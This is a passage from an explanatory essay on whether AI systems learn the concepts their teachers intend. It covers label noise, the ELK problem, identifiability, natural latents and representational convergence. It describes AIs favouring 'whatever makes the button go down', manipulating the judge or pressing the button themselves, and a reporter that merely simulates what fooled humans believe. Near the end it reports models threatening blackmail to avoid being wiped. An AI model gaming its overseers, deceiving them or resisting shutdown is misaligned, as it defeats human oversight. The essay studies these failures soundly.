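| 2,500 | 242 bits | 240 bits |
| 10,000 | 848 bits | 240 bits |

Each bit of difference doubles the odds in the rival's favor, so after 10,000 labels they are about 2⁶⁰⁸ to 1. More data of the same kind only increases them.

More careful labelling postpones the crossover. With one mistake in a thousand labels, the noise adds about 0.0114 bits per label, and the rival needs about 17,500 labels to catch up. If the rival can predict only half of the original 1% of mistakes, it needs about 5,700 labels. If the mistakes are random, no concept can predict them, and "strawberry" stays ahead however many labels are added. The danger comes from mistakes with a pattern, such as those of a judge who accepts every good plastic copy.

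The figure of 200 bits matters most because it assumes the learner already models people well and needs only a short pointer to the part of its model that describes the judge. A learner that had to build a model of human psychology from scratch might need ten million extra bits, which would delay the crossover to about 124 million labels. Yudkowsky warns that the problem may therefore appear late. During development, an AI might understand strawberries but not the judge and pass every test, then switch to the more accurate concept once it also understands the judge.

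### Trying to keep the judge out of the concept

Experiments would make matters worse. An AI that wanted to know whether plastic strawberries count could put one on the pedestal, and the judge would press the button. It could also build a small robot to press the button. Both results would favour "whatever makes the button go down". A third person with an override button wouldn't solve this, because the AI could predict and manipulate her as well. Yudkowsky suggests the AI would have to describe the rival concepts to people and ask which they meant.

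A conservative AI would instead stay as close as possible to the cases the judge approved. If every strawberry in training came from one supermarket, the AI would buy the same brand from the same shop. This should keep it away from plastic copies and robots, but it would have little guidance when a nurse faces a situation unlike any in the training scenes.

Another approach is to keep the judge out of the goal, even though the best predictor of the labels includes her. The AI's model would have one part for the fruit and another for the judge, and the designer would let the AI learn only a direct relation between the fruit and the labels. This separation is sensible, since someone can predict a colleague's mistakes without wanting to repeat them.

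But Yudkowsky expects the learned concept to end up depending on the judge again. The AI might learn an extremely complicated property of the object on the pedestal that amounts to "would convince this judge", and that property would still predict the labels better than "strawberry". Designers might prevent this by fixing a limit on the concept's complexity once the AI has learnt it well enough, or by confining all inferences about the judge to the part of the model that represents her. Yudkowsky thinks such methods could work, and suggests testing them in a toy model where the judge makes regular mistakes and the AI can reach the button.

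Each of these methods also requires the designer to know which part of the model represents the fruit and which represents the judge. This is easy in a toy model but much harder in a network that has formed its own concepts.

### A translator and a simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the same difficulty in an AI that knows more than its teachers. Their example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. An AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted videos, and the AI chooses actions whose video they rate highly. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The AI's model must somehow include the tampering, or it couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards.

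The designers want to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. They train an extra part of the network, the *reporter*, to answer such questions, using only cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two quite different reporters would answer correctly in all of these cases.

- A *direct translator* converts the AI's model of the world into human terms. If the model records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag".
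- A *human simulator* takes the predicted video and works out what a person who watched it would believe.

The two reporters disagree when the video would fool a person, which is when the designers most need an honest answer. If the people labelling the training cases make any mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes. Even if the labels are perfect, both reporters fit them equally well, and training produces whichever one the procedure happens to favour.

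Christiano and colleagues try to break the tie with better data. One person could operate the vault, try to trick an observer, and then label the result with what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that people could think of. The operator exploits flaw number 9, while the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer, but one that checks all hundred flaws gets it right and still reasons entirely in human terms. That reporter would miss an attack that depended on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

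AI assistants might teach people enough to label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues reply that a network may learn things in training more easily than any scientific process could explain them to us. They also consider searching directly for the changes to the human picture of the world that would make its predictions most accurate. But the most accurate picture may not include the concepts "diamond" or "robber", and then people couldn't use it to label anything except the video itself.

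Extra rules for training face similar counterexamples. One proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary more, because a translator's answers should change with hidden facts, while a human simulator's depend only on the actions and what the camera shows. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that uses the AI's hidden state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would consider possible after seeing the video. Its answers vary a great deal but don't indicate which situation is real.

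Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a strategy if they find one plausible counterexample. Their arguments don't establish how often training would produce a human simulator, but they show that a perfect record on questions people can answer is weak evidence that the AI will answer the others honestly.

### Whose pointing counts?

Steiner once hoped to treat reference as a separate skill. He began with an AI that has a model of the world and a classifier trained on examples of good behaviour, and that chooses plans the classifier rates as good. The AI seemed to lack only the ability to tell what its examples were pointing at, so he looked for a way to train that ability and add it to the AI.

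Steiner considered a game in which the AI sees some objects and scores points for finding the boundary that people would find obvious. But the best possible player of this game predicts "the things the humans would give as examples", which can differ from what the humans meant because humans make mistakes. As in Yudkowsky's version, the difference would appear only when the AI was very intelligent and working outside its training conditions. Steiner concluded that he had been training the AI to play the wrong game.

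In a better game, the AI would treat the teacher as another player who knows the right concept and chooses examples to convey it. If she gives only real strawberries when a plastic one would also fool people, that suggests plastic ones don't count. Steiner liked this idea until he noticed that the AI first has to know who the other player is. It might take the player to be the whole process that produces the examples, in which case "what the player means" is once again whatever gets the label. The designer has to tell the AI that the player is the human, which is already an act of reference.

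Steiner stopped treating reference as a skill to add to a finished learner and decided that the AI had to start by understanding people. When he tried to describe people in enough detail, he found nothing in his models that was simply "the values".

His obstacle resembles the hybrid theory's, where "animal species" had to refer to something before "cat" could. It may be less serious here, because causal theories work best for particular, observable things, such as a judge in a control room. A name or a photograph might be enough to pick her out. But she pressed the button for the scarf, so the AI also has to distinguish what she meant from what she did.

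## When must two learners arrive at the same concepts?

The AI's task would be much easier if it already had the judge's concepts under other names. She would then only have to show it, by pointing, which of its own concepts she meant. The AI would already have her concepts if any learner that models the world well must arrive at the same ones, and machine learning researchers have proved a good deal about when this happens in models with latent variables.

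A model is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would single out one version of it, or one up to harmless relabelling. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, state the strict form. Let x be what the learner observes, such as an image, and let θ be a complete version of the model, including its latent variables. For any two versions θ and θ′,

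if p(x | θ) = p(x | θ′) for every x, then θ = θ′.

Two learners that used such a model and made the same predictions would also have to share the same latent variables. Models with latent variables rarely meet this standard, so researchers usually allow minor differences, such as in the order of the variables or their units.

### Rotating the latent variables

Suppose that every image of a strawberry depends on two latent variables, its ripeness r and its size s. Across all strawberries, each variable follows a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1), and the two are independent. One learner models the images with r and s, while another uses

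a = (r + s)/√2 and b = (s − r)/√2.

A strawberry with r = 1 and s = 1 has a = 1.41 and b = 0. So a measures something like "large and ripe", and b measures something like "large for its ripeness".

The variables r = (a − b)/√2 and s = (a + b)/√2 are also independent standard Gaussians, because their joint probability density depends only on r² + s², which equals a² + b². The learner that uses a and b can therefore generate an image by computing r and s and then doing exactly what the other learner does. The two models give every image the same probability, so we cannot tell them apart from any number of images. The change from a and b to r and s is a rotation by 45°, and any other angle works equally well.

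The difference can still be harmful. If a designer found the variable a, mistook it for ripeness and told a robot to increase it, the robot would look for larger strawberries as well as riper ones. But this is a mild case, because the learner still has all the information about ripeness, spread over two variables. The designer could find the right combination using a few strawberries of known ripeness.

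Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove a much more general result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is *disentangled* if changing one of the true factors behind the data changes only one of the learner's variables. For any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations mix every variable into every other and leave the overall distribution unchanged. For example, if two variables are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one can convert each to a Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotate the pair, and convert the results back to variables spread evenly between 0 and 1.

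A representation that disentangles the original variables entangles the transformed ones. Both sets of variables produce the same data, so a learner that sees only the data cannot tell which set is the true one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this holds even with infinite data. The transformations can be nonlinear, so a few labels may not be enough to undo them.

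The theorem covers arbitrary data, and real images might have extra structure that helps, so Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, using six methods designed to find disentangled representations. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without access to the true factors. The methods are old now, but the theorem also applies to newer ones that make no further assumptions.

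Putnam's permutations of a language also pair one change with another that cancels its effect on the evidence. But a permutation only reinterprets the same machine, whereas learners with different latent variables are different machines, and may act differently if someone attaches a goal to one of the variables. New sentences never rule out a permuted interpretation, because the permutation applies to them too, but a new kind of data can rule out a rotation of the latent variables. Locatello and colleagues also assume that a particular set of factors produced the data, so their theorem is about underdetermination rather than the indeterminacy Quine argued for.

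### What stops the rotation

Suppose the learner also knows the month each strawberry was picked, and requires its latent variables to be independent within every month. Size has mean 0 and variance 1 in every month, but the distribution of ripeness changes. The covariance of a and b, which measures how much they vary together, is zero here only if they are independent.

| Month | Average ripeness | Variance of ripeness | Covariance of a and b |
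|---|---|---|---|
| July | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| June | 0 | 4 | −1.5 |
| August | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The June data rule out a and b, because a strawberry with a high value of one tends to have a low value of the other. The only rotations that keep the new variables independent in both June and July are quarter turns, and a quarter turn just swaps ripeness and size and reverses the sign of one. The August data don't narrow the choice further, because when only the average changes, the cloud of points moves but stays round, and rotating a round cloud doesn't change its shape.

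Khemakhem and colleagues prove this kind of result for images that depend on the latent variables in almost any nonlinear way, provided that different latent values would give different images if there were no noise. If there are n latent variables, and the distribution of each has k parameters that change with the month, the proof requires nk + 1 sufficiently different months. Two Gaussians whose averages and variances both change require five months. In most cases the learner then recovers the true variables up to their order and a separate change of scale for each. They also prove that the August problem is a real exception.

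In a simulation with five latent variables and 40 segments in place of months, their method recovered variables whose average correlation with the true ones was above 0.95. Three methods that ignored the segments failed. The researchers also published a proof for discrete observations, but later found an error in it and withdrew the claim. Their simulations suggest that the result may still hold for discrete observations, which would matter for a learner that reads text.

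Predicting change over time can also supply the missing constraint. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) considers a learner that predicts its next latent state from earlier ones. If the prediction errors are Gaussian with the same spread everywhere, a learner that stretched one part of the latent space would also stretch the errors there, and they would no longer have the assumed form. This rules out arbitrary nonlinear changes to the latent variables.

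A learner can also get evidence from interventions. Someone might water or shade some of the plants, and the learner would compare the images from before and after. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) shows that a logarithmic number of interventions is enough to recover the latent variables and the causal relations between them, so doubling the number of variables adds only a few interventions. Each intervention may change several variables at once, and the learner doesn't need to be told which. So few can be enough because three interventions, for example, can affect a variable in 2³ = 8 different patterns, which can tell eight variables apart. The paper also gives guarantees for a finite amount of data, which most earlier theorems lack.

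All these theorems depend on assumptions about how the world produced the data. For example, riper strawberries may well be larger, since they have had longer to grow. If so, ripeness and size are not independent within a month, and a learner that requires its variables to be independent may learn a different pair, such as ripeness and how large a strawberry is for its ripeness.

### Finding only some of the concepts

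A teacher can convey "strawberry" without the AI recovering every factor behind the image. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) aim to identify only the concepts someone cares about. They treat a concept as a direction in the space of latent variables. An image's position along that direction gives its value for the concept, such as how red the object is. The learner receives one general set of images and several filtered sets, for example one of dark red objects and another of small dark red objects.

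If the general dataset depends on 1,000 latent variables, earlier methods need about 1,000 datasets to recover them all. Rajendran and colleagues show that n + 2 datasets are typically enough to identify n concepts, so five concepts need only seven. The learner does not have to know which concepts each dataset was filtered for. But the filtering must have Gaussian noise, and for any two concepts, some dataset must select for one and not the other. The learner then recovers each concept except for its scale and zero point. In simulations with two to four concepts, the average correlation between recovered and true values ranged from 0.86 to 0.98.

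This target is much more realistic, but someone has to do the filtering. If the judge does it, the learner's concept will cover any plastic copies she lets through.

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) drops the assumptions about the form of the distributions and relies on differences between classes of examples. For any two classes, it shows how to separate the concepts that belong to only one of them from the rest. A teacher could use this by contrasting strawberries with raspberries. Identifying concepts that do not vary between classes requires a further assumption, that each concept affects only a few of the observed variables.

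Even a learner that has recovered all the right variables doesn't know what people call them. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) treats matching variables to human concepts as a separate step, which uses labels to find the variable for each concept and convert its scale. Pointing is much easier once the variables have been recovered. If the AI has 1,000 candidate variables and each label rules out half of those that remain, ten labels are enough. But the labels still fit a variable for the judge's belief at least as well as one for the fruit.

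### Two networks that agree

*An Empirically Grounded Identifiability Theory Will Accelerate Self-Supervised Learning Research* (2025) distinguishes *absolute* identifiability, where a learner recovers the factors that produced the data, from *relative* identifiability, where two learners end up with matching variables, whether or not those variables are the true factors. A teacher needs only relative identifiability to be understood.

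A theorem of this kind covers a large family of networks, including language models. Such a network turns the text so far, x, into a list of numbers f(x), and has another list g(y) for each possible next token y (a word or part of a word). It gives y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products. Suppose two networks with lists of the same length give exactly the same probabilities, and the lists in one of them vary in every direction. Then some invertible matrix A turns one network's lists for texts into the other's, so that f(x) = A f′(x) for every text x. Any concept that is a weighted sum of the numbers in f(x) is therefore also a weighted sum of the numbers in f′(x), and vice versa.

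But the theorem assumes that two networks give exactly the same probabilities, and separately trained networks never do. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, measure the difference between two networks' predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is closely related to the quantity that ordinary training reduces. They prove that two networks can be as close as you like on this measure and still have internal lists that no linear transformation can make match.

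For example, two image classifiers might both give "cat" nearly 100% for every picture of a cat, even though one represents cats close to dogs and the other represents them close to trucks. The difference affects only the tiny probability left over, most of which goes to "dog" in the first and "truck" in the second. As the classifiers become more confident, the KL divergence between their predictions shrinks towards zero, but their representations of cats stay just as different. Nielsen and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism in networks trained on small photographs.

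A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, shows that the networks' internal lists must be similar if their *logits* are close. Logits are the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, and they differ noticeably even between probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion. A small KL divergence guarantees close logits only if no probability falls below some minimum τ, and then the squared distance between the logits is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 possible tokens, about as many as GPT-2 has, τ can't be more than 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 would then guarantee only that the squared distance is below about 23,000, which is too weak to be useful. When the researchers trained one network to copy another, matching the logits preserved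 the original's readable concepts much better than minimising the KL divergence.

These results concern the last layer of a network. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends them to earlier layers, with a guarantee that depends on how much the later layers stretch or compress their inputs.

If something similar is true of people and machines, agreement about ordinary cases is weak evidence of shared concepts. An AI and its teacher could make the same predictions about nearly everything and differ only about very improbable events, such as coming across a perfect plastic strawberry in everyday life.

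### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result that holds however a network computes its predictions. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the world. They assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in two parts of it, X₁ and X₂, but may explain these observations with entirely different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is. Anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could then work out hers, and so translate her concept into his terms.

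The theory uses two conditions on a latent variable Λ.

- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). Everything that the two parts tell us about each other goes through Λ.
- *Redundancy*: either part is enough to work out Λ without the other, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A *natural latent* meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two chunks of the gas some distance apart give almost the same temperature, so redundancy holds. Mediation also holds because, once we know the temperature, the motions of the molecules in one chunk give us almost no further information about those in the other.

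The central theorem is that a mediating variable determines any redundant variable. Suppose M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is a redundant variable with the values "yes" and "no". Once we fix the value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the values of R that we work out from each are also independent. If R still had a 30% chance of being "yes", these two values would differ 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. But redundancy means that they never differ, so the chance of "yes" must be 0 or 1, which means that M determines R.

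This gives Alice her guarantee if her latent variable is natural. Wentworth and Lorell assume that each agent fully explains how the two parts are related, so both agents' variables must mediate. Since Bob's variable mediates and Alice's is redundant, his determines hers.

Among variables that mediate, the natural latents are exactly those with guaranteed translation. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since once X₁ is known, X₂ gives no further information about it. He can equally well use X₂. If Alice's variable is a function of every variable Bob might choose, it must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is what redundancy requires. If both agents' variables are natural latents, each determines the other, and the agents have the same concept up to relabelling.

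The assumption that Alice's variable mediates is essential. A commenter in the online discussion of *Natural Latents* pointed out that a constant is a function of every other variable but explains none of them.

This is a better reason to expect shared concepts than an appeal to simplicity, because the agents need not measure simplicity in the same language. Wentworth and Lorell also suggest why natural latents might be common in practice. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how the two parts are related, so a learner with limited capacity has a reason to use it. It is also the largest variable that can be learned from either part alone, which makes it useful to a learner that can't rely on any single input.

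### Two thousand coin flips

Exact redundancy is rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version of the theorem. The redundancy error is the number of bits of uncertainty about R that can remain after someone has seen one of the parts. The mediation error measures, also in bits, how far the two parts are from being independent once M is known. The uncertainty about R that remains once M is known is then at most

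mediation error + 2 × redundancy error.

In the worked example, Carol has a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. X₁ and X₂ are the two batches, M is the bias, and R is the median of the first batch.

The flips are independent once the bias is known, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines R exactly. The second batch nearly always has the same median, but may not if the coin is close to fair. Averaging over all possibilities, Wentworth and Lorell compute a redundancy error of 0.058 bits.

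A rough calculation gives almost the same figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so the median is in doubt only if the bias is between 0.47 and 0.53. That happens 6% of the time, and in those cases there is up to one bit of uncertainty, so the average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits.

The theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Only one of the two batches has any error, so a more careful proof halves this to 0.058. The true figure is about 0.04 bits, so the theorem's bound is not extremely loose here.

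The translation works in only one direction. An agent who thinks in terms of exact biases can nearly always say what "mostly heads" means, but an agent whose only concept is "mostly heads" can't recover a bias of 0.73. "Mostly heads" is not itself a natural latent, because it does not mediate between batches of flips. A coin that gives mostly heads may land heads 51% of the time or 99%, so even if we know it gives mostly heads, the first batch still helps to predict the second.

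### What the agents must already share

A natural latent does not always exist. Two strawberries from the same plant both carry its genes, so the genes are redundant. But the same weather ripened both, so even when we know the genes, one strawberry's sweetness is still evidence about the other's. Including the weather in the latent variable would restore mediation, but nobody can infer a whole summer's weather from one strawberry, so redundancy would fail. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if the two parts are independent given some quantity that each part determines with certainty. The interesting cases are usually approximate. Whether "treats people well" is approximately a natural latent is much less clear than whether temperature is.

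The agents must also make the same predictions. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, a commenter hoped that an AI only slightly better than humans at predicting some part of the world would need concepts for it that map onto ours. That result would be very valuable, but according to the reply, the theorems do not always hold when the agents' predictions agree only approximately. The classifiers that placed cats near dogs or near trucks are a reason to take this problem seriously. A version of the theory based on Solomonoff induction does hold for approximate agreement, though it presumably brings back the question of which programming language to use.

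A real model has many latent variables, which concern different parts of the world. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of *condensation* deals with this case, and *A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of a condensation theorem. In a small example from *Elementary condensation*, a 2026 blog post, a coin toss picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen from two on that topic, such as "cat" and "dog" for animals.

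Storing each word separately takes two bits per word, so answering a question about two of the words requires reading four bits. But the pair contains only three bits of information, because the words share a topic. A model that stores the topic once and marks it as relevant to all three words needs to read only three bits. Condensation scores a model by how many unnecessary bits it reads. If two models read no unnecessary bits, then for any group of words they must store the same shared information, counting information marked as relevant to larger groups that include that group.

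When the scores are good but not perfect, the match can be looser. *Research directions in condensation* describes two models of a random walk that divide time at different points. A variable in one model need not correspond to any single variable in the other, but a few of the other model's variables together nearly determine it. If human and AI concepts are related like this, the AI may have no single concept that matches "strawberry", and the teacher's labels would have to pick out a combination of concepts. The post also calls for less artificial examples. *Elementary condensation* tried the scores on small language models but did not test whether two well-scoring models agree.

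Both theories assume that the agents divide their observations in the same way. *Condensation and relevance* describes the hope of starting with agreement on a few objective observables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and deriving agreement on abstract concepts from it. That starting point is reasonable for two physicists with the same thermometer, but Quine's linguist could not assume it for a speaker who might divide the scene into rabbit stages. *Elementary condensation* notes that dividing even ordinary text into phrases instead of word positions would give different concepts.

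Which concepts are natural latents in the strawberry task depends on the choice of observations. Let X₁ be the camera image and X₂ the button press, and suppose that the judge sees only what the camera sees and always presses the button as intended. Then "looks like a strawberry to the judge" is an exact natural latent. The image and the button press each determine it, and once it is known, nothing else in the image helps to predict the press. Whether the fruit is real is not a natural latent here, because a good plastic copy produces the same image and the same press. Another commenter on *Natural Latents* made the general point that people often care about things that typical sensors fall far short of determining.

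"Strawberry" would be a much better candidate for a natural latent if X₁ and X₂ were samples of flesh from opposite sides of the fruit. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. The judge uses "strawberry" to mean the latent variable that the two pieces of flesh share, but the AI has only the camera and the button to work that out from.

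## Which concepts do trained networks take from examples?

A network trained on photographs and a network trained on text have no inputs in common. But if both have learned what strawberries are, both should represent strawberries as more like raspberries than like tractors. Researchers can check whether the two networks' similarities match without knowing what any number inside either network stands for. The theorems about natural latents give conditions under which two ideal learners must share a concept, and these comparisons show how far real networks share concepts.

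### Comparing neighbours

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

A network turns each input into a *vector*, a list of numbers, and inputs that it treats as similar get vectors that are close together. For each picture in a collection, Huh and colleagues listed the pictures with the closest vectors in one network, did the same for a second network, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. If each list has ten entries and four appear in both, the picture scores 0.4. The alignment of the two networks is the average score over all pictures.

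They compared 78 vision models in this way on photographs of places. The models that did best on a broad set of visual tasks had similar neighbours, while the weaker ones varied more. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the pictures.

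That alignment reached only 0.16 out of 1. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 with lists of ten drawn from 1,000 pictures, so 0.16 can be far above chance even when most of the neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues don't say whether the remaining difference is noise or a real disagreement.

Huh and colleagues describe an older experiment, from 2015, in which Lenc and Vedaldi joined the first layers of one network to the last layers of another, with a simple trained layer in between. One network had been trained to recognise objects and the other to recognise places. The combination still worked well, but early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Early layers in vision networks respond to features such as edges at different angles, so this is better evidence that networks share basic visual features than that they share concepts.

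### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many tasks has fewer ways to do them all well, and that a larger network is more likely to find the best way. They also expect larger networks to tend more strongly toward simple solutions, though what is simple for a network depends on its inputs.

They also give a mathematical argument, for an idealised world made up of separate events. A camera turns each event into an image, and a speaker turns it into words. A learner sees pairs of images and has to tell whether the two occurred close together in time or came from random moments. It does this by giving each image a vector f(x) such that, up to a constant,

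f(a)·f(b) = log [ P(a | b) / P(a) ].

Here P(a) is the probability of seeing a, and P(a | b) is the probability of seeing a when b is nearby. Suppose strawberries turn up 1% of the time overall, but 25% of the time near cream. The ratio of P(a | b) to P(a) is 25, and its natural logarithm is about 3.2. If each event has exactly one image and one description, and no two events share either, the words "strawberry" and "cream" occur together exactly as often as the images do. A learner trained only on text therefore arrives at the same 3.2 as one trained only on images.

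Something like this seems to happen with colours. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often they occur together in photographs, and separately from language models trained on text. Both estimates roughly matched the similarities people perceive. A language model trained only on text can still learn that red is closer to orange than to blue.

The argument fails when different events look the same. A strawberry and a good plastic copy produce the same image, so the camera doesn't satisfy the assumption, and the theorem doesn't cover the case the teacher most needs to settle. Huh and colleagues recognise the general limitation. They suggest that two networks can agree only to the extent that their inputs share information, and they found that language models aligned better with vision models when the captions were more detailed. They also give "I believe in the freedom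 of speech" as an example of a sentence that no photograph could convey. The concept "treats people well" may be nearly as hard to convey that way.

### What do the scores measure?

Similarity scores between networks can rise for reasons unrelated to the world. If a researcher reports the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of another, networks with more layers will tend to score higher because there are more pairs to choose from.

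In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected for effects like this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled inputs, where one network's vector for a strawberry might be paired with the other's vector for a tractor. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after this correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of vectors no longer showed a clear increase with network size, but measures based on neighbours still did. Larger networks agreed more about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours were.

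This limits a teacher. Two networks can both place raspberries and plastic strawberries close to strawberries but differ on which is closer. If they draw the boundary of the concept by distance, they will then put different things inside it.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may itself have removed the trend. They show that the way it treats the maximum over layers can make the increase disappear, so it is still unclear whether the whole arrangement converges. The evidence for agreement about neighbours is stronger, since that agreement survives the correction.

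Another problem is that networks can be similar before they have learnt anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, using centered kernel alignment (CKA), one of the measures that compare whole arrangements. Training lowered the similarity score from 0.864, for networks with random weights, to 0.612.

This is a good reason not to treat a high CKA score as a sign of shared knowledge. It is a weaker objection to the results about neighbours, which used a different measure. But the same work found that the trained models agreed mostly in the layers that process the input, before the model produces an answer, and agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. If that is typical, two models could represent the scene with the nurse similarly and still respond to it differently.

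How much the networks agree also depends on which differences we ignore, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues. Suppose we count two networks as equivalent whenever some linear transformation turns the first one's vectors into the second's. If the first network represents 500 pictures by vectors of 1,000 numbers, and none of these vectors is a weighted sum of the others, the two networks will always count as equivalent, even if the second one's vectors are random. Requiring identical distances between vectors, however, would be too strict for networks of different sizes.

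*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus about what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) is more sceptical, and argues that a shared structure doesn't settle what the structure represents, so the disjunction problem remains. If two networks both give real and plastic strawberries the same vector, their representations match, but neither network can tell the two kinds apart. Convergence makes an AI more likely to have a concept close to ours where the data distinguish that concept from the alternatives, but it doesn't determine which concept the AI has when the data never separate them.

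### Translation without a dictionary

A stronger test is to translate between two networks without giving the translator any matched pairs of items. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with *embedding models*, networks that turn a passage of text into a single vector. They gave one model a million passages and another model a million different passages, then trained a translator, vec2vec, on the two sets of vectors.

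The translator converts each vector into a shared format and then into the other model's format. A second network learns to distinguish the translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to make this difficult. But a translator could produce a set of vectors that looks genuine while giving each passage the wrong vector, so Jha and colleagues added more conditions. A vector translated there and back must end up close to the original, and passages whose vectors were close together before translation must stay close together.

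For one pair of models, the full method matched 91% of passages to the right vector out of 8,192 candidates. Removing either the condition on distances or the condition on round trips reduced correct matches to almost none.

The results for models built on different architectures varied a good deal with the kind of text.

| Test material | Candidates | Correct matches, depending on the pair |
|---|---|---|
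| Wikipedia material like the training text | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Wikipedia material, to or from a model also trained on images | 8,192 | 0–72% |

Some of the perfect scores elsewhere in the study are less impressive than they seem. When two models shared an architecture, the untranslated vectors already matched at least 99% of the Wikipedia passages. Across architectures, the untranslated vectors did no better than chance, so the high scores in the first row are impressive. The method is also unreliable. Jha and colleagues trained several translators for each pair and kept the best, and when they cut one model's passages from a million to 10,000, the success rate fell to 1%.

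Translation could have failed because, if the vectors are rearranged in a way that keeps every relation between them, no comparison can reveal the change, as with Quine's proxy functions. A perfectly round cloud of points, like the one for ripeness and size, can be rearranged in many such ways. The translator's success shows that the vectors for English text form a much more irregular shape, which fits onto another model's shape in few ways.

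This result is encouraging for a teacher who wants to find a counterpart of her concept in an AI, as long as the AI learnt from similar material. All of these models learnt from text that people wrote, and the drop on medical records suggests that the match is much less reliable on text unlike the translator's training text. The result also doesn't refute Quine, since he could still reinterpret both models together.

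Neither Huh and colleagues nor Jha and colleagues set out to test moral concepts. They used photographs, captions, colours, encyclopaedia text, tweets sorted by topic, company emails and patient records labelled with diseases. A passage about a nurse who comforts a patient truthfully is nearly the same as one about a nurse who comforts him with a lie, except for the moral difference. Two models could agree on the topic of both passages, and on most of their neighbours, without agreeing on which nurse treated the patient well. The finding that language models rank broad human values much as people do is more direct evidence about moral concepts, but the test was coarse.

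### Good behaviour in the wrong category

Even if an AI has a concept very close to "treats people well", training may attach its behaviour to one of its thousands of other concepts. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. For example, a robot that learnt to fetch strawberries from blue punnets might go on skilfully fetching blue punnets after someone had filled them with plums.

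A well-documented case comes from the safety training of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI that handles email learns that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the Claude 4 models did this. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, rather than training that had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, and good behaviour in conversation had not carried over to a model acting on its own. There the model seemed to treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and to continue it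 with an AI that schemes, as its original training text suggested.

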